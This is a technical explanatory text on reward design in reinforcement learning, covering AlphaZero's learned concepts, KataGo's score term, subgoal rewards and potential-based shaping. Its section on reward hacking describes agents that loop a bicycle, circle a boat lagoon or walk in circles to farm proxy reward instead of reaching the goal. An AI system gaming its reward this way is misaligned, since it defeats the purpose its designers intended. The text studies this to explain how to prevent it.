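### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They took some concepts from the features that Stockfish 8 scores in its evaluation and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

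To look for a concept, McGrath and colleagues showed the network 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity of its units, 16,384 in each of 20 layers. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts the concept's score from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. They kept most of the weights at zero to limit how much the probe could calculate on its own. They tested the probe on 30,000 new positions, and repeated the process for each layer and for versions of the network saved at different stages of training.

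A probe might succeed because the concept is easy to calculate from the board, or because a formula with so many inputs can fit almost anything. McGrath and colleagues checked for both possibilities by fitting probes to the network's raw input and by training probes to predict random numbers.

Many concepts became easier to predict as training went on. Probes for Stockfish's total score were inaccurate at first, improved after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and levelled off by step 128,000. The best explained more than 75% of the variation in the score. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one move. Some concepts, including several about pawns, never became predictable.

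These probes show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information. McGrath and colleagues therefore also predicted AlphaZero's estimate v from the concepts. Material began to matter at 16,000 training steps, king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000, and control of space later. When they used only the number of each type of piece to predict v, the weights were close to the usual textbook piece values by 128,000 steps.

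Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, came to similar conclusions before he saw these results, by studying samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The 16,000-step version misjudged material in complicated positions and lost games as a result. The 32,000-step version judged material well but underestimated attacks on its king, including those for which the 64,000-step version had sacrificed material. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could often tell which of these sacrifices to accept, and then defend and win.

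AlphaZero never received a reward for capturing a piece or protecting its king. Material and king safety affected its estimates because they helped predict the result. The weight it gives a rook is therefore an estimate of how much the rook improves its chance of winning, and other features of the position can outweigh it.

The evidence is still indirect, because McGrath and colleagues measured correlations and did not test whether changing the network's internal activity changed its moves. They note that a probe may detect something that only accompanies a concept. For example, a network could respond to open lines near the king without representing king safety. However, an earlier experiment supports the finding about material. According to Silver and colleagues, Beal and Smith used temporal-difference learning to estimate the values of the chess pieces, starting from random values and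 using only self-play.

### Winning margins in Go

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first of three games. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who explained after the game that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning", whatever the margin. The score is therefore a poor measure of how close the game was.

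Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. A riskier move wins by 20 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe move has an expected reward of 0.98 and the risky one 0.90. If the reward were the margin in points, the safe move would have an expected reward of 0.49 and the risky one 18. Which reward is right depends on whether the task is to win as often as possible or to maximize the average margin.

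A program can also give up points without making itself any safer. If two moves both win for certain, they have the same value, even if one wins by 20 points and the other by half a point, so the program may pick either. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues call the weaker choices slack moves in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020). They warn that a program can occasionally lose a won game this way, because its estimates are imperfect and its lead slowly disappears.

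The same reward can produce strange play in a lost position. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go software developer Kierulf criticizes some of AlphaGo's moves in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only one it lost. Moves such as 87 and 161 made threats that Lee could easily answer and gave up points or future opportunities. When every move has a low chance of winning, the estimated differences between moves are small, so a small error can determine the choice. The program also gets no reward for losing by a smaller margin.

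### KataGo's extra predictions

Go is scored point by point, with each player counting the points he or she occupies or surrounds. A win or loss leaves out most of this information. KataGo therefore learns to predict the owner of every point at the end of the game and the final difference in score, as well as the winner.

Wu trains these predictions as extra tasks, like those in NeuroChess, by adding terms to the loss. If KataGo predicts that Black will own a corner and White ends up with it, the ownership term increases and the learning rule corrects the prediction. KataGo receives no reward for owning the corner or for predicting its owner correctly.

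The predictions help with credit assignment. Suppose KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner. If it learned only from the result, it would need many games to learn which part of the board had caused the loss. The error in the ownership prediction points directly to that corner, and training to reduce the error also changes the parts of the network that estimate the chance of winning.

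Wu measured the effect by training a version without the ownership and score predictions. After about two days, the full program had an Elo rating of 1329 and the version without them had 1139. A gap of 190 points means that the stronger player should score about 75% against the weaker one. The weaker version needed about 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating, the largest effect among the six changes Wu tested. Removing another extra task, predicting the opponent's next move, made training take 1.30 times as long.

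KataGo also changes what the program maximizes. Its search adds a score term to the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

u(x) = ±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, and π is the mathematical constant. The program sets x₀ to the margin it predicts at the start of each search. In the main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens for large differences, so the term never adds or subtracts more than c.

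With c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0 on a full-size board, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01 and a win by 20 points about 1.26. The safe move from the earlier example is then worth 0.99 and the risky one 1.13. A program maximizing this quantity would choose the risky move, even though it raises the chance of losing by 4 percentage points. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, where a program that maximizes only its chance of winning may choose unhelpful moves.

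The score term is part of what KataGo tries to maximize, while the ownership and score predictions only help it learn. The experiment does not fully separate their effects, because the search needs the score predictions to calculate the score term. Removing the predictions probably disabled that term as well, so some of the 190 points may come from the term. KataGo still receives no reward for points it holds during the game, because both parts of the total depend on the final position.

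With these and other improvements, KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu estimated that it used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computing power. Researchers later trained opponents that could beat KataGo.

### Rewards based on a ranking of results

A designer who wants a program to win by more must decide how much a larger margin is worth against a greater chance of winning. Schmidt and colleagues describe KataGo's score term as a hand-tuned curve. They also mention SAI, a Go program that gives artificial bonus points to the losing side, so that the leader has to build a larger real margin to stay ahead.

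With their own method, the designer only has to rank the possible outcomes, for example by placing quick wins above slow wins and slow losses above quick ones. After each game, the program compares the outcome with those of recent games. If it is better than a fraction f of them, the reward is 2f − 1, so an outcome better than 75% of recent ones gets a reward of 0.5. As the program improves, the reward for the same outcome may fall.

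Because these rewards keep changing, the network cannot usefully learn to predict them directly. It predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remain if the game ends in a win or in a loss. The program then uses the latest ranking to convert these predictions into a value.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on a small game played with two chess kings on a 3-by-9 board. Each king tries to capture the other or reach the opposite end of the board. A program that received only +1, 0 or −1 often made moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, and some of its games against a perfect player reached the move limit. It also never learned to delay a loss for as long as possible. A program with a hand-tuned reward for quick wins soon played perfectly, but its reward was the same formula the researchers used to score the test. The program that used only the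 ranking also learned to play perfectly, though it started more slowly.

Ranking results still leaves open how much risk the program should take. Suppose a program has won half of its recent games. Its slowest win earns about 0, its quickest win about 1 and its quickest loss about −1. A gamble with a 60% chance of the quickest win and a 40% chance of the quickest loss is worth about 0.2, so the program would choose it over a certain but slow win. Schmidt and colleagues offer a variant that gives less weight to a comparison between two wins, or between two losses, than to one between a win and a loss. The designer must again choose a number, in this case the weight. At half weight, the slow win is worth about 0.25 and the gamble about 0.15, so the program takes the certain win.

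### Learning from the next position instead of the result

AlphaZero trains its value estimates on the final result, while TD-Gammon trained most of its estimates on the next estimate. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares the two approaches with modern networks. Both use the same reward, which comes only at the end of the game.

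In *approximate value iteration*, the program looks one move ahead and uses the best available value as its training target:

y(s) = max over moves a of [R(s, a) − γV(s′)]

The minus sign is there because V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. If three moves lead to positions worth 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 to the opponent, and none ends the game, the undiscounted target is 0.2. The program needs no tree search and does not have to wait for the game to finish.

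In 20 training runs on each of two games, Connect Four and Hex on a 7 by 7 board, Boige and colleagues never saw the program's estimates grow without limit. They had good reason to expect this failure, because the program trains a network on its own estimates and learns the value of the best move even when it plays a random one, as it did 30% of the time in the main experiments. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad". Boige and colleagues suggest that errors may partly cancel out because the sign changes with each move, but they did not test this explanation.

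Perfect solvers exist for both games, so Boige and colleagues could compare each estimate with the true value. Value iteration gave more accurate estimates than their version of AlphaZero, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. Part of the reason may be that the game results used to train AlphaZero reflect exploratory moves and mistakes, while the solvers give the value under perfect play. Value iteration estimates that value more directly because it takes the best move at each step.

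Boige and colleagues also played the programs against each other, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Looking only one move ahead, the value-iteration program averaged, against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

In the larger games of Othello and 9 by 9 Go, the value-iteration program looked only one move ahead and lost more games than it won against MiniZero. MiniZero is an independent program based on AlphaZero's method, and it used 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when the researchers replaced its value estimates with those from value iteration and left its search unchanged. Boige and colleagues conclude that tree search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values, though they did not test chess or full-size Go.

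## Paying for subgoals: how it misleads and when it helps

TD-Gammon, AlphaZero and KataGo learned without any reward for subgoals such as a lead in material. Designers of other programs often reward subgoals, especially when an untrained program would almost never reach the final goal by luck. These rewards can make a hard task learnable, but a program can also learn to collect them without ever reaching the goal.

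### The argument against paying for subgoals

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, for two reasons. First, a program learns to maximize whatever reward it receives, whether the designer meant that reward to define the goal or to hint at how to reach it. Second, a program can reach a subgoal, such as control of the center of the board, without winning. If the designer rewards both subgoals and winning, the program may get the most reward by pursuing the subgoals at the expense of winning.

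These premises show only that rewarding subgoals can lead a program away from the goal. Whether it does depends on the size of the rewards and on how the program can collect them. The premise about maximizing also fits a program that has finished learning better than one that has just started, which may be far from maximizing anything. A reward that would mislead an expert program could help a beginner.

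Sutton and Barto return to the subject in a later chapter. They understand the temptation to pay for subgoals when rewards are sparse, a difficulty that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the "plateau problem" in 1961. But they recommend putting the designer's knowledge into the value function instead. The program then starts with the estimate

V(s) = v₀(s) + w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

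Here v₀ is the designer's guess, each x is a feature of the position, and each w is a weight that starts at zero. In chess, v₀ might be 0.05 times the program's lead in points of material, so the program initially values an extra rook at 0.25. If it keeps losing after taking rooks and exposing its king, it will change the weights on features such as king safety until its estimates for those positions fall. The guess affects where learning starts, but the reward still depends only on the result. Sutton and Barto caution that such a guess does not always speed up learning.

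### Paying for captures in chess

Suppose a designer gives a chess program a reward of 0.1 for every point of material it captures, on top of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program captures 3 points and quickly checkmates its opponent, its return is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If it captures 30 points and loses, its return is −1 + 3 = 2.0, so training will favor the loss.

The order of these two games depends on the payment:

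| Payment per point | Win after capturing 3 points | Loss after capturing 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.015 | −0.85 |

The returns are equal when the payment is 2/27, or about 0.074. Below that, the win earns more.

A designer could make the reward for captures small enough that every win still has a higher return than every draw, and every draw a higher return than every loss. The opponent starts with 39 points of material. Promoting a pawn to a queen raises its value from 1 point to 9, so if the opponent promoted all eight pawns, the program could capture up to 103 points. At a reward of 0.005 per point, captures would add at most 0.515 to the return, which is too little to change the order of wins, draws and losses.

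Even this reward can mislead the program, which chooses moves by their expected return. Suppose White can give mate at once or first capture pieces worth another 20 points, which would add 0.1 to the return. Losing instead of winning lowers the return by 2, so the program should delay mate if doing so adds less than a 5% chance of losing. With a reward of 0.0005 per point, it would accept an added risk of up to 0.5%. If the delay carries no risk and the designer uses no discount, any reward for captures will make the program take the remaining pieces before it gives mate.

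Small rewards for captures may also have a large effect early in training. A program that rarely checkmates its opponent draws most of its games, so captures account for much of the difference in return between moves. The program may learn to take pieces long before it learns to win. It then has to try sacrifices to learn their value, but its preference for material makes it less likely to try them.

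Rewarding captures also encourages even exchanges. If the reward is 0.1 per point of material and the players trade queens, each receives 0.9. Their returns no longer add up to zero, so a search like AlphaZero's could not convert one player's estimate into the other's by reversing the sign. The designer could fix this by subtracting 0.1 per point for the pieces the program loses. But a program that finished 25 points ahead in material and lost the game would still have a return of −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for a win with level material.

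### Reward hacking: the bicycle and the boat

A chess player can capture at most 15 pieces, which limits the total reward for captures. Many other tasks have no such limit because the program can return to an earlier state and earn the same reward again.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They eventually solved the task, but according to Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, rewarding the program for progress toward the goal taught it to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely.

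A loop like this pays if the program earns more for approaching the goal than it loses for moving away. Suppose it earns 0.01 for every meter closer and loses nothing for riding back. In a circle 40 meters across, it gets 40 meters closer and then 40 meters further away, earning 0.4 per lap. Riding 1,000 meters straight to the goal earns 10 for progress, which 25 laps would match, and the circling can continue. If the program lost 0.01 for every meter in the wrong direction, a lap would earn nothing. (Rewards built on this principle can leave the best policy unchanged.)

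Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The program started in the top left corner and received a reward for reaching the bottom right, plus an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 moves. Over 100 episodes, the program got worse at reaching the goal as it learned to collect the extra reward by moving in a cycle.

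The discount factor in this experiment was 0.99, so the 38 moves of the direct route were worth about 32 at the start, plus the discounted reward for the goal. Moving right and left between two squares was worth about 50. The direct route would have been better only if the reward for the goal had been at least about 27.

The same paper includes a task where extra rewards did much less harm. The program had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and it earned a small bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The program could keep collecting this bonus only by keeping the pole up, which was the goal. The bonus was still imperfect, since the program would have earned none for holding the pole perfectly upright.

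OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race.

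The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored about 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of intermediate rewards that changed the best policy. This is slightly misleading, because OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing the race. The rewards for hitting targets had replaced the goal, whereas the bicycle's progress reward was meant to help the program reach a goal. A fixed reward for finishing would have changed the best policy only if it was larger than the reward the boat could get by staying in the lagoon.

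Both programs are examples of *reward hacking*, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats the reward's intended purpose. Neither program tampered with its reward, as the word "hacking" suggests. Each found a good way to maximize the reward it received. Reward hacking differs from a failure to learn, in which the program earns little reward and also misses the goal.

### A glider that needed frequent rewards

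Sutton and Barto also describe a task in which a final reward failed. In 2016, Reddy and colleagues trained a program to fly a simulated glider in rising columns of air, which birds and glider pilots use to gain height. Each flight lasted two and a half minutes. Once a second, the program could change the glider's bank angle and the angle at which its wings met the air.

Reddy and colleagues first rewarded the program at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The program did not learn successfully in flights of a realistic length. Passing each correction back to earlier steps, as TD(λ) does, did not help.

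They then tried other rewards. The best one was given at every step and depended on how fast the air around the glider was rising and how quickly that speed was changing. After a few hundred flights, the program had learned to spiral upward inside the column of rising air, and the glider almost never touched the ground.

A final reward gives little guidance about 150 separate decisions, especially in turbulence, where a good decision can be followed by a sudden loss of height. The discount factor, which Sutton and Barto give as 0.98, may have added to the difficulty. If Reddy and colleagues also used this factor with the final reward, that reward would have been worth only about 5% of its full value (0.98¹⁴⁹) at the start of the flight.

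The frequent reward was also hard to exploit. The air's upward speed, added up second by second, is the height the glider gains from the air. The program could collect this part of the reward only by staying in rising air, as the researchers wanted. Without discounting, the changes in the air's upward speed add up to the difference between its final and initial values, so the glider could gain little reward by repeatedly entering and leaving the column. This reward tracked height gained much more closely than a reward for captures tracks progress towards a win.

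### Rewards for programs with limited abilities

The glider's reward was closely related to its designers' goal, but Sutton and Barto also discuss experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) in which the best reward could differ from what the designer wanted.

In this approach, a computer searches through possible reward functions. It lets a program learn from each one for a set number of steps, then scores the program's behavior by the designer's own measure of success. In experiments, small details of the reward could greatly affect this score, and intuition was not always enough to find a good reward.

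Let J(π) be the designer's measure of a policy π, such as the share of games it wins, and let L(r) be the policy that a program learns from reward r in the time available. A program without limits, rewarded according to J, would find the policy with the highest J, and no other reward could improve on it. A limited program may fall short of that policy. If r* is the best reward for this program, then

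J(L(r*)) ≥ J(L(J))

because the designer could always choose J itself as the reward. Another reward is better if it leads the program to a policy with a higher J in the same time.

Suppose a chess program considers only rewards in the next ten moves. If it is rewarded only for the result, then in most openings it has no reason to prefer one sensible move to another. If it is also rewarded for captures, it can learn to win pieces, and it will probably win more games. A designer who cares only about wins may therefore do better by rewarding captures too. Sutton and Barto compare this to animals seeking certain tastes because they cannot measure the nutritional value of food directly.

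These findings are compatible with the argument against rewarding subgoals, because that argument is about which behavior earns the highest return, while the experiments are about what a program can learn despite its limits. The same reward for captures could help the program that looks ten moves ahead and mislead a stronger one that can prolong a won game to collect more pieces. A designer who chooses a reward to suit a weak program therefore has to check it again when the program gets more training or computing power.

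Designers can also change the reward during training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught rats to press a lever by first rewarding any movement toward it. Sutton and Barto recommend a similar approach for programs, starting with rewards that a beginner can earn and gradually moving to the real one. A chess designer could reward captures in the early games and then reduce that reward to zero. The designer could also make the task easier at first, by starting the program from positions where it can give mate in one move and then moving to positions further from the end of the game. The program would then need no reward for captures, because even a beginner would sometimes win.

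### How people and language models design rewards

Sutton and Barto write that designers usually find a reward by informal trial and error. If the program learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer adjusts the reward and tries again. The designer judges the program by the same standards the reward is meant to express. This process can catch obvious failures, such as a program that rides a bicycle in circles. But it only gives evidence about the program, tasks and amount of training that the designer tried.

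*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards written by people with rewards written by language models. Most of the tasks took place on small grids, where a program could see only part of its surroundings. In one, called DoorKey, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, read a description of each task and wrote a reward function in code. In the main grid experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a program for 3,000 episodes with each type of reward and repeated the training ten times.

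These were the average success rates over the last 100 episodes in four of the tasks:

| Task | Final reward only | Designed by people | Haiku's first attempt | Haiku after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 by 8) | 2.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Extra rewards helped most in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the program had to complete several steps in order and rarely reached the goal without help. In FourRooms, which had no separate subgoals, every type of extra reward lowered the average result, including the one people had designed. They did not help in LavaGap either, although results there varied widely between runs. Even with extra rewards, no method succeeded even 1% of the time in a long task that required moving a ball, finding a key,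 opening a door and picking up a box.

Haiku's first attempts were unreliable. To find out why results varied, Wang and colleagues trained a program five times with each of five reward functions Haiku had written for the larger DoorKey task. They estimated that differences between the reward functions accounted for 96% of the variation in success, though with so few runs the true figure could be as low as 66%.

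One of these first attempts gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The program learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1, 50 steps forward would give the same total, and reaching the goal would end the step rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding every step can favor longer episodes in this way.

A one-time bonus, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, avoids this problem. The reward function has to record that it has given the bonus, or the program could drop the key and pick it up again to collect more. But even a one-time bonus can change which route the program takes, such as by leading it to fetch a key it doesn't need. Rewards for captures in chess are also one-time bonuses, since a player can take each piece only once, but together they can still outweigh the reward for the game's result.

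Wang and colleagues revised a reward by running a short trial of 500 episodes and giving Haiku the results, with warnings about likely problems. One rule flagged possible reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 but the program succeeded less than 20% of the time. This rule is useful because it checks the reward against a separate measure of success, but it can raise false alarms. Simulated running tasks had no final goal to reach, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the reward was about 2,000. The rule therefore flagged every trial, and Haiku removed useful parts of the reward in response.

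Much of the improvement from revision came from general advice about common mistakes. When Haiku received only the trial results and a request to improve the reward, the success rates were 68.6% in the larger DoorKey task and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When it also received a list of common mistakes, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. With specific warnings added, the averages were 97.6% and 86.7%, as shown in the table, but the results varied too much to establish that the warnings caused this last gain.

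Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list of mistakes and a full description of the task's controls before their first attempt. Haiku's first rewards now led to success rates of 79.2% in DoorKey and 52.1% in KeyCorridor, compared with 91.1% and 84.2% for those written by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. Revising the rewards raised the average success rate in five of the six combinations of model and task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

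## Intermediate rewards that leave the best play unchanged

The simulated bicycle would have earned nothing by circling if the program had lost as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gained for approaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. For each step from s to the next state s′, the program receives its normal reward plus

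F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate the program already uses. Adding rewards to speed up learning is known as *reward shaping*, and this form of it as *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues proved that it preserves the optimal policies: any policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is optimal without them, and vice versa. The potential can be any function of the state, even a foolish one.

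The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the idea with a row of four squares leading to a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the program can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely. If the designer instead gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without shaping.

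### Why the extra rewards cancel

Consider an episode that passes through the states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and ends in S_N. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …

The term γΦ(S₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state in the middle of the episode. Only the two ends remain:

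γᴺΦ(S_N) − Φ(S₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, shaping changes the return from G to G − Φ(S₀). The program cannot influence Φ(S₀), because S₀ is the state before its first move.

The same sum works from any later state. Let q(s, a) be the *action value*, the expected return when the program takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. With shaping, it becomes

q′(s, a) = q(s, a) − Φ(s)

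Suppose three moves from a position are worth 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the position has a potential of 0.3. With shaping, they are worth 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. Each move's value drops by 0.3, so the best move stays the best. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy whose expected return is 0.05 below the best possible will still be 0.05 below it with shaping.

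The result holds only if the shaping reward uses the same discount as the program and the potential depends on the state alone. Without a discount, every episode must also eventually end, whatever the program does. Chess satisfies this condition because the 75-move rule stops any game in which neither side makes progress. In a task that never ends, a discount below 1 shrinks the last term toward zero, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits.

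### Material as a potential in chess

Let Φ be 0.1 times the program's lead in points of material, with no discount and a potential of 0 once the game is over. Suppose the program wins a knight, later sacrifices its queen, and then gives mate:

| Event | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a knight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sacrifices the queen | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
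| Gives mate | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 | 1 |

The program gains 0.3 for the knight and loses 0.9 for the queen. Checkmate adds 1 for the win and 0.6 because the potential rises from −0.6 to 0. The total is 1, the same as without shaping. A program that lost the game while 25 points ahead in material would have gained 2.5 along the way, but it would lose all of that at the end and finish with −1.

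Since each step covers the program's move and the opponent's reply, an even exchange gives a reward of zero. If White takes a knight and Black immediately takes one back, the material balance is the same at White's next turn.

### The potential of a finished game

If a finished game no longer has a potential of 0 and the program keeps the potential of the final position, the return becomes the result plus 0.1 times the final lead in material. The winning sacrifice then earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, less than a draw with an extra rook (0.5). The reward again favors material over checkmate, as it did when the designer rewarded captures and penalized lost pieces, because that scheme also didn't cancel those rewards and penalties at the end of the game.

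Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how badly designed intermediate rewards can make a program prefer the worse of two endings. The first ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of 0 and no discount, the program gets a total of 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second.

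Withholding the shaping reward on the last move does not solve the problem. In the chess example, mate would then add only its own reward of 1, and the total would still be 0.3 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.4. The last move needs a shaping reward that cancels the sum of the earlier ones.

This also applies when a designer cuts a game short, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's longest chess games. With the material potential, a side five points ahead when the game stopped would have had to lose 0.5 in reward. The same position could keep its usual potential in games that continued beyond it.

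Without a discount, the final potential doesn't have to be 0, as long as it is the same for every ending. With a discount, a final potential of C adds γᴺC to the return, which depends on the length of the episode. A positive C would therefore favor shorter games, and a negative C longer ones.

### Why other extra rewards can mislead

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials makes a worse policy optimal in some task.

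*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives a three-state proof that extra rewards can change the best play if they don't come from a potential. The program can go from the first state to the third directly or by way of the second. If the extra rewards come from a potential, they must add up to the same total on both routes. Suppose instead that they add up to 0 on the direct route and 0.4 on the detour. Now choose a task that itself gives a reward of 0.2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is better by 0.2 under the task's own rewards, but adding the extra rewards makes the detour better by 0.2.

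The proof uses a task chosen to expose the flaw in the reward, so it applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the rules of the task or its rewards. A designer who knows more can safely use other rewards. For example, if a certain move always turns a won position into a lost one, penalizing that move leaves the best play unchanged, whether or not the penalty comes from a potential. Doubling every reward also leaves the best play unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

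### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, v*, which gives each state its expected return under the best possible policy. With Φ = v*, the best move from every state has a shaped value of 0, and every worse move has a value below 0. If a position is worth 0.4 and two moves lead to positions worth 0.4 and 0.1, their shaping rewards are 0 and −0.3. The program can choose correctly from the next reward alone, without working out the distant consequences of a move.

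But a designer who had this potential would hardly need to train the program. Under perfect play, every chess position is worth +1, 0 or −1, and a table of these values would solve the game. In practice the designer has to approximate them with an evaluation function, such as a material count. The theorem guarantees that using a bad evaluation as the potential won't change the best play, but it doesn't help the designer find a good one.

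Ng and colleagues tested approximate potentials on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. For the potential, they estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8, so a square ten steps away had a potential of −12.5. A program heading toward the goal advances by roughly 0.8 squares per attempt, and each square closer raises the potential by 1.25. The shaping reward is therefore about 1 on average, which offsets the −1 for the step. They also tried a potential half as large.

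In another experiment, the program had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This is a payment for subgoals, but one that the program cannot profit from repeating. A second version used a more finely tuned estimate.

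Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. But the grids were a favorable test, because the distance to the goal was a good estimate of the number of steps remaining, and few tasks offer such a simple estimate.

### Potentials and starting values

Sutton and Barto recommend putting the designer's knowledge into the program's initial value estimates rather than the reward. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for many programs this has exactly the same effect as potential-based shaping.

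His proof uses Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning in which the program keeps a table of estimated action values, Q(s, a). After each step it calculates the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state, and adds a fraction of the error to Q(s, a).

Take two programs that have the same experiences. The shaped program receives the extra rewards and starts with 0 everywhere in its table. The unshaped program receives no extra rewards, but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose that up to some moment, the corresponding entries in the two tables have changed by the same amounts. Each entry in the unshaped program's table is then still higher by the potential of its state. If Q stands for the shaped program's entries, the unshaped program's next error is

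r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Rearranging the terms gives

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the shaped program's error. The next change is therefore the same in both tables. Neither table has changed at the start, so the changes stay equal throughout training.

For example, suppose both programs sacrifice a queen for the first time, moving from a position with a potential of 0.3 to one with a potential of −0.6, with no discount. The shaped program has an estimate of 0 and gets a reward of −0.9, so its error is −0.9. The unshaped program has an estimate of 0.3, gets no reward and reaches a position it values at −0.6, so its error is also −0.9. With a step size of 0.1, their estimates fall to −0.09 and 0.21, which are still 0.3 apart.

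The two programs also choose moves with the same probabilities, if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates for the moves in a position. This is true of the usual methods, such as playing the highest-rated move most of the time and a random one otherwise. The equivalence requires a potential of 0 at the end of the game, because both programs value a finished game at 0.

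Wiewiora concludes that when a program stores its value estimates in a table, a designer should simply set the starting values, which takes less work than adding rewards. Shaping may still be useful when the program can't list its states, because calculating a potential for each position is easier than giving a neural network particular starting estimates.

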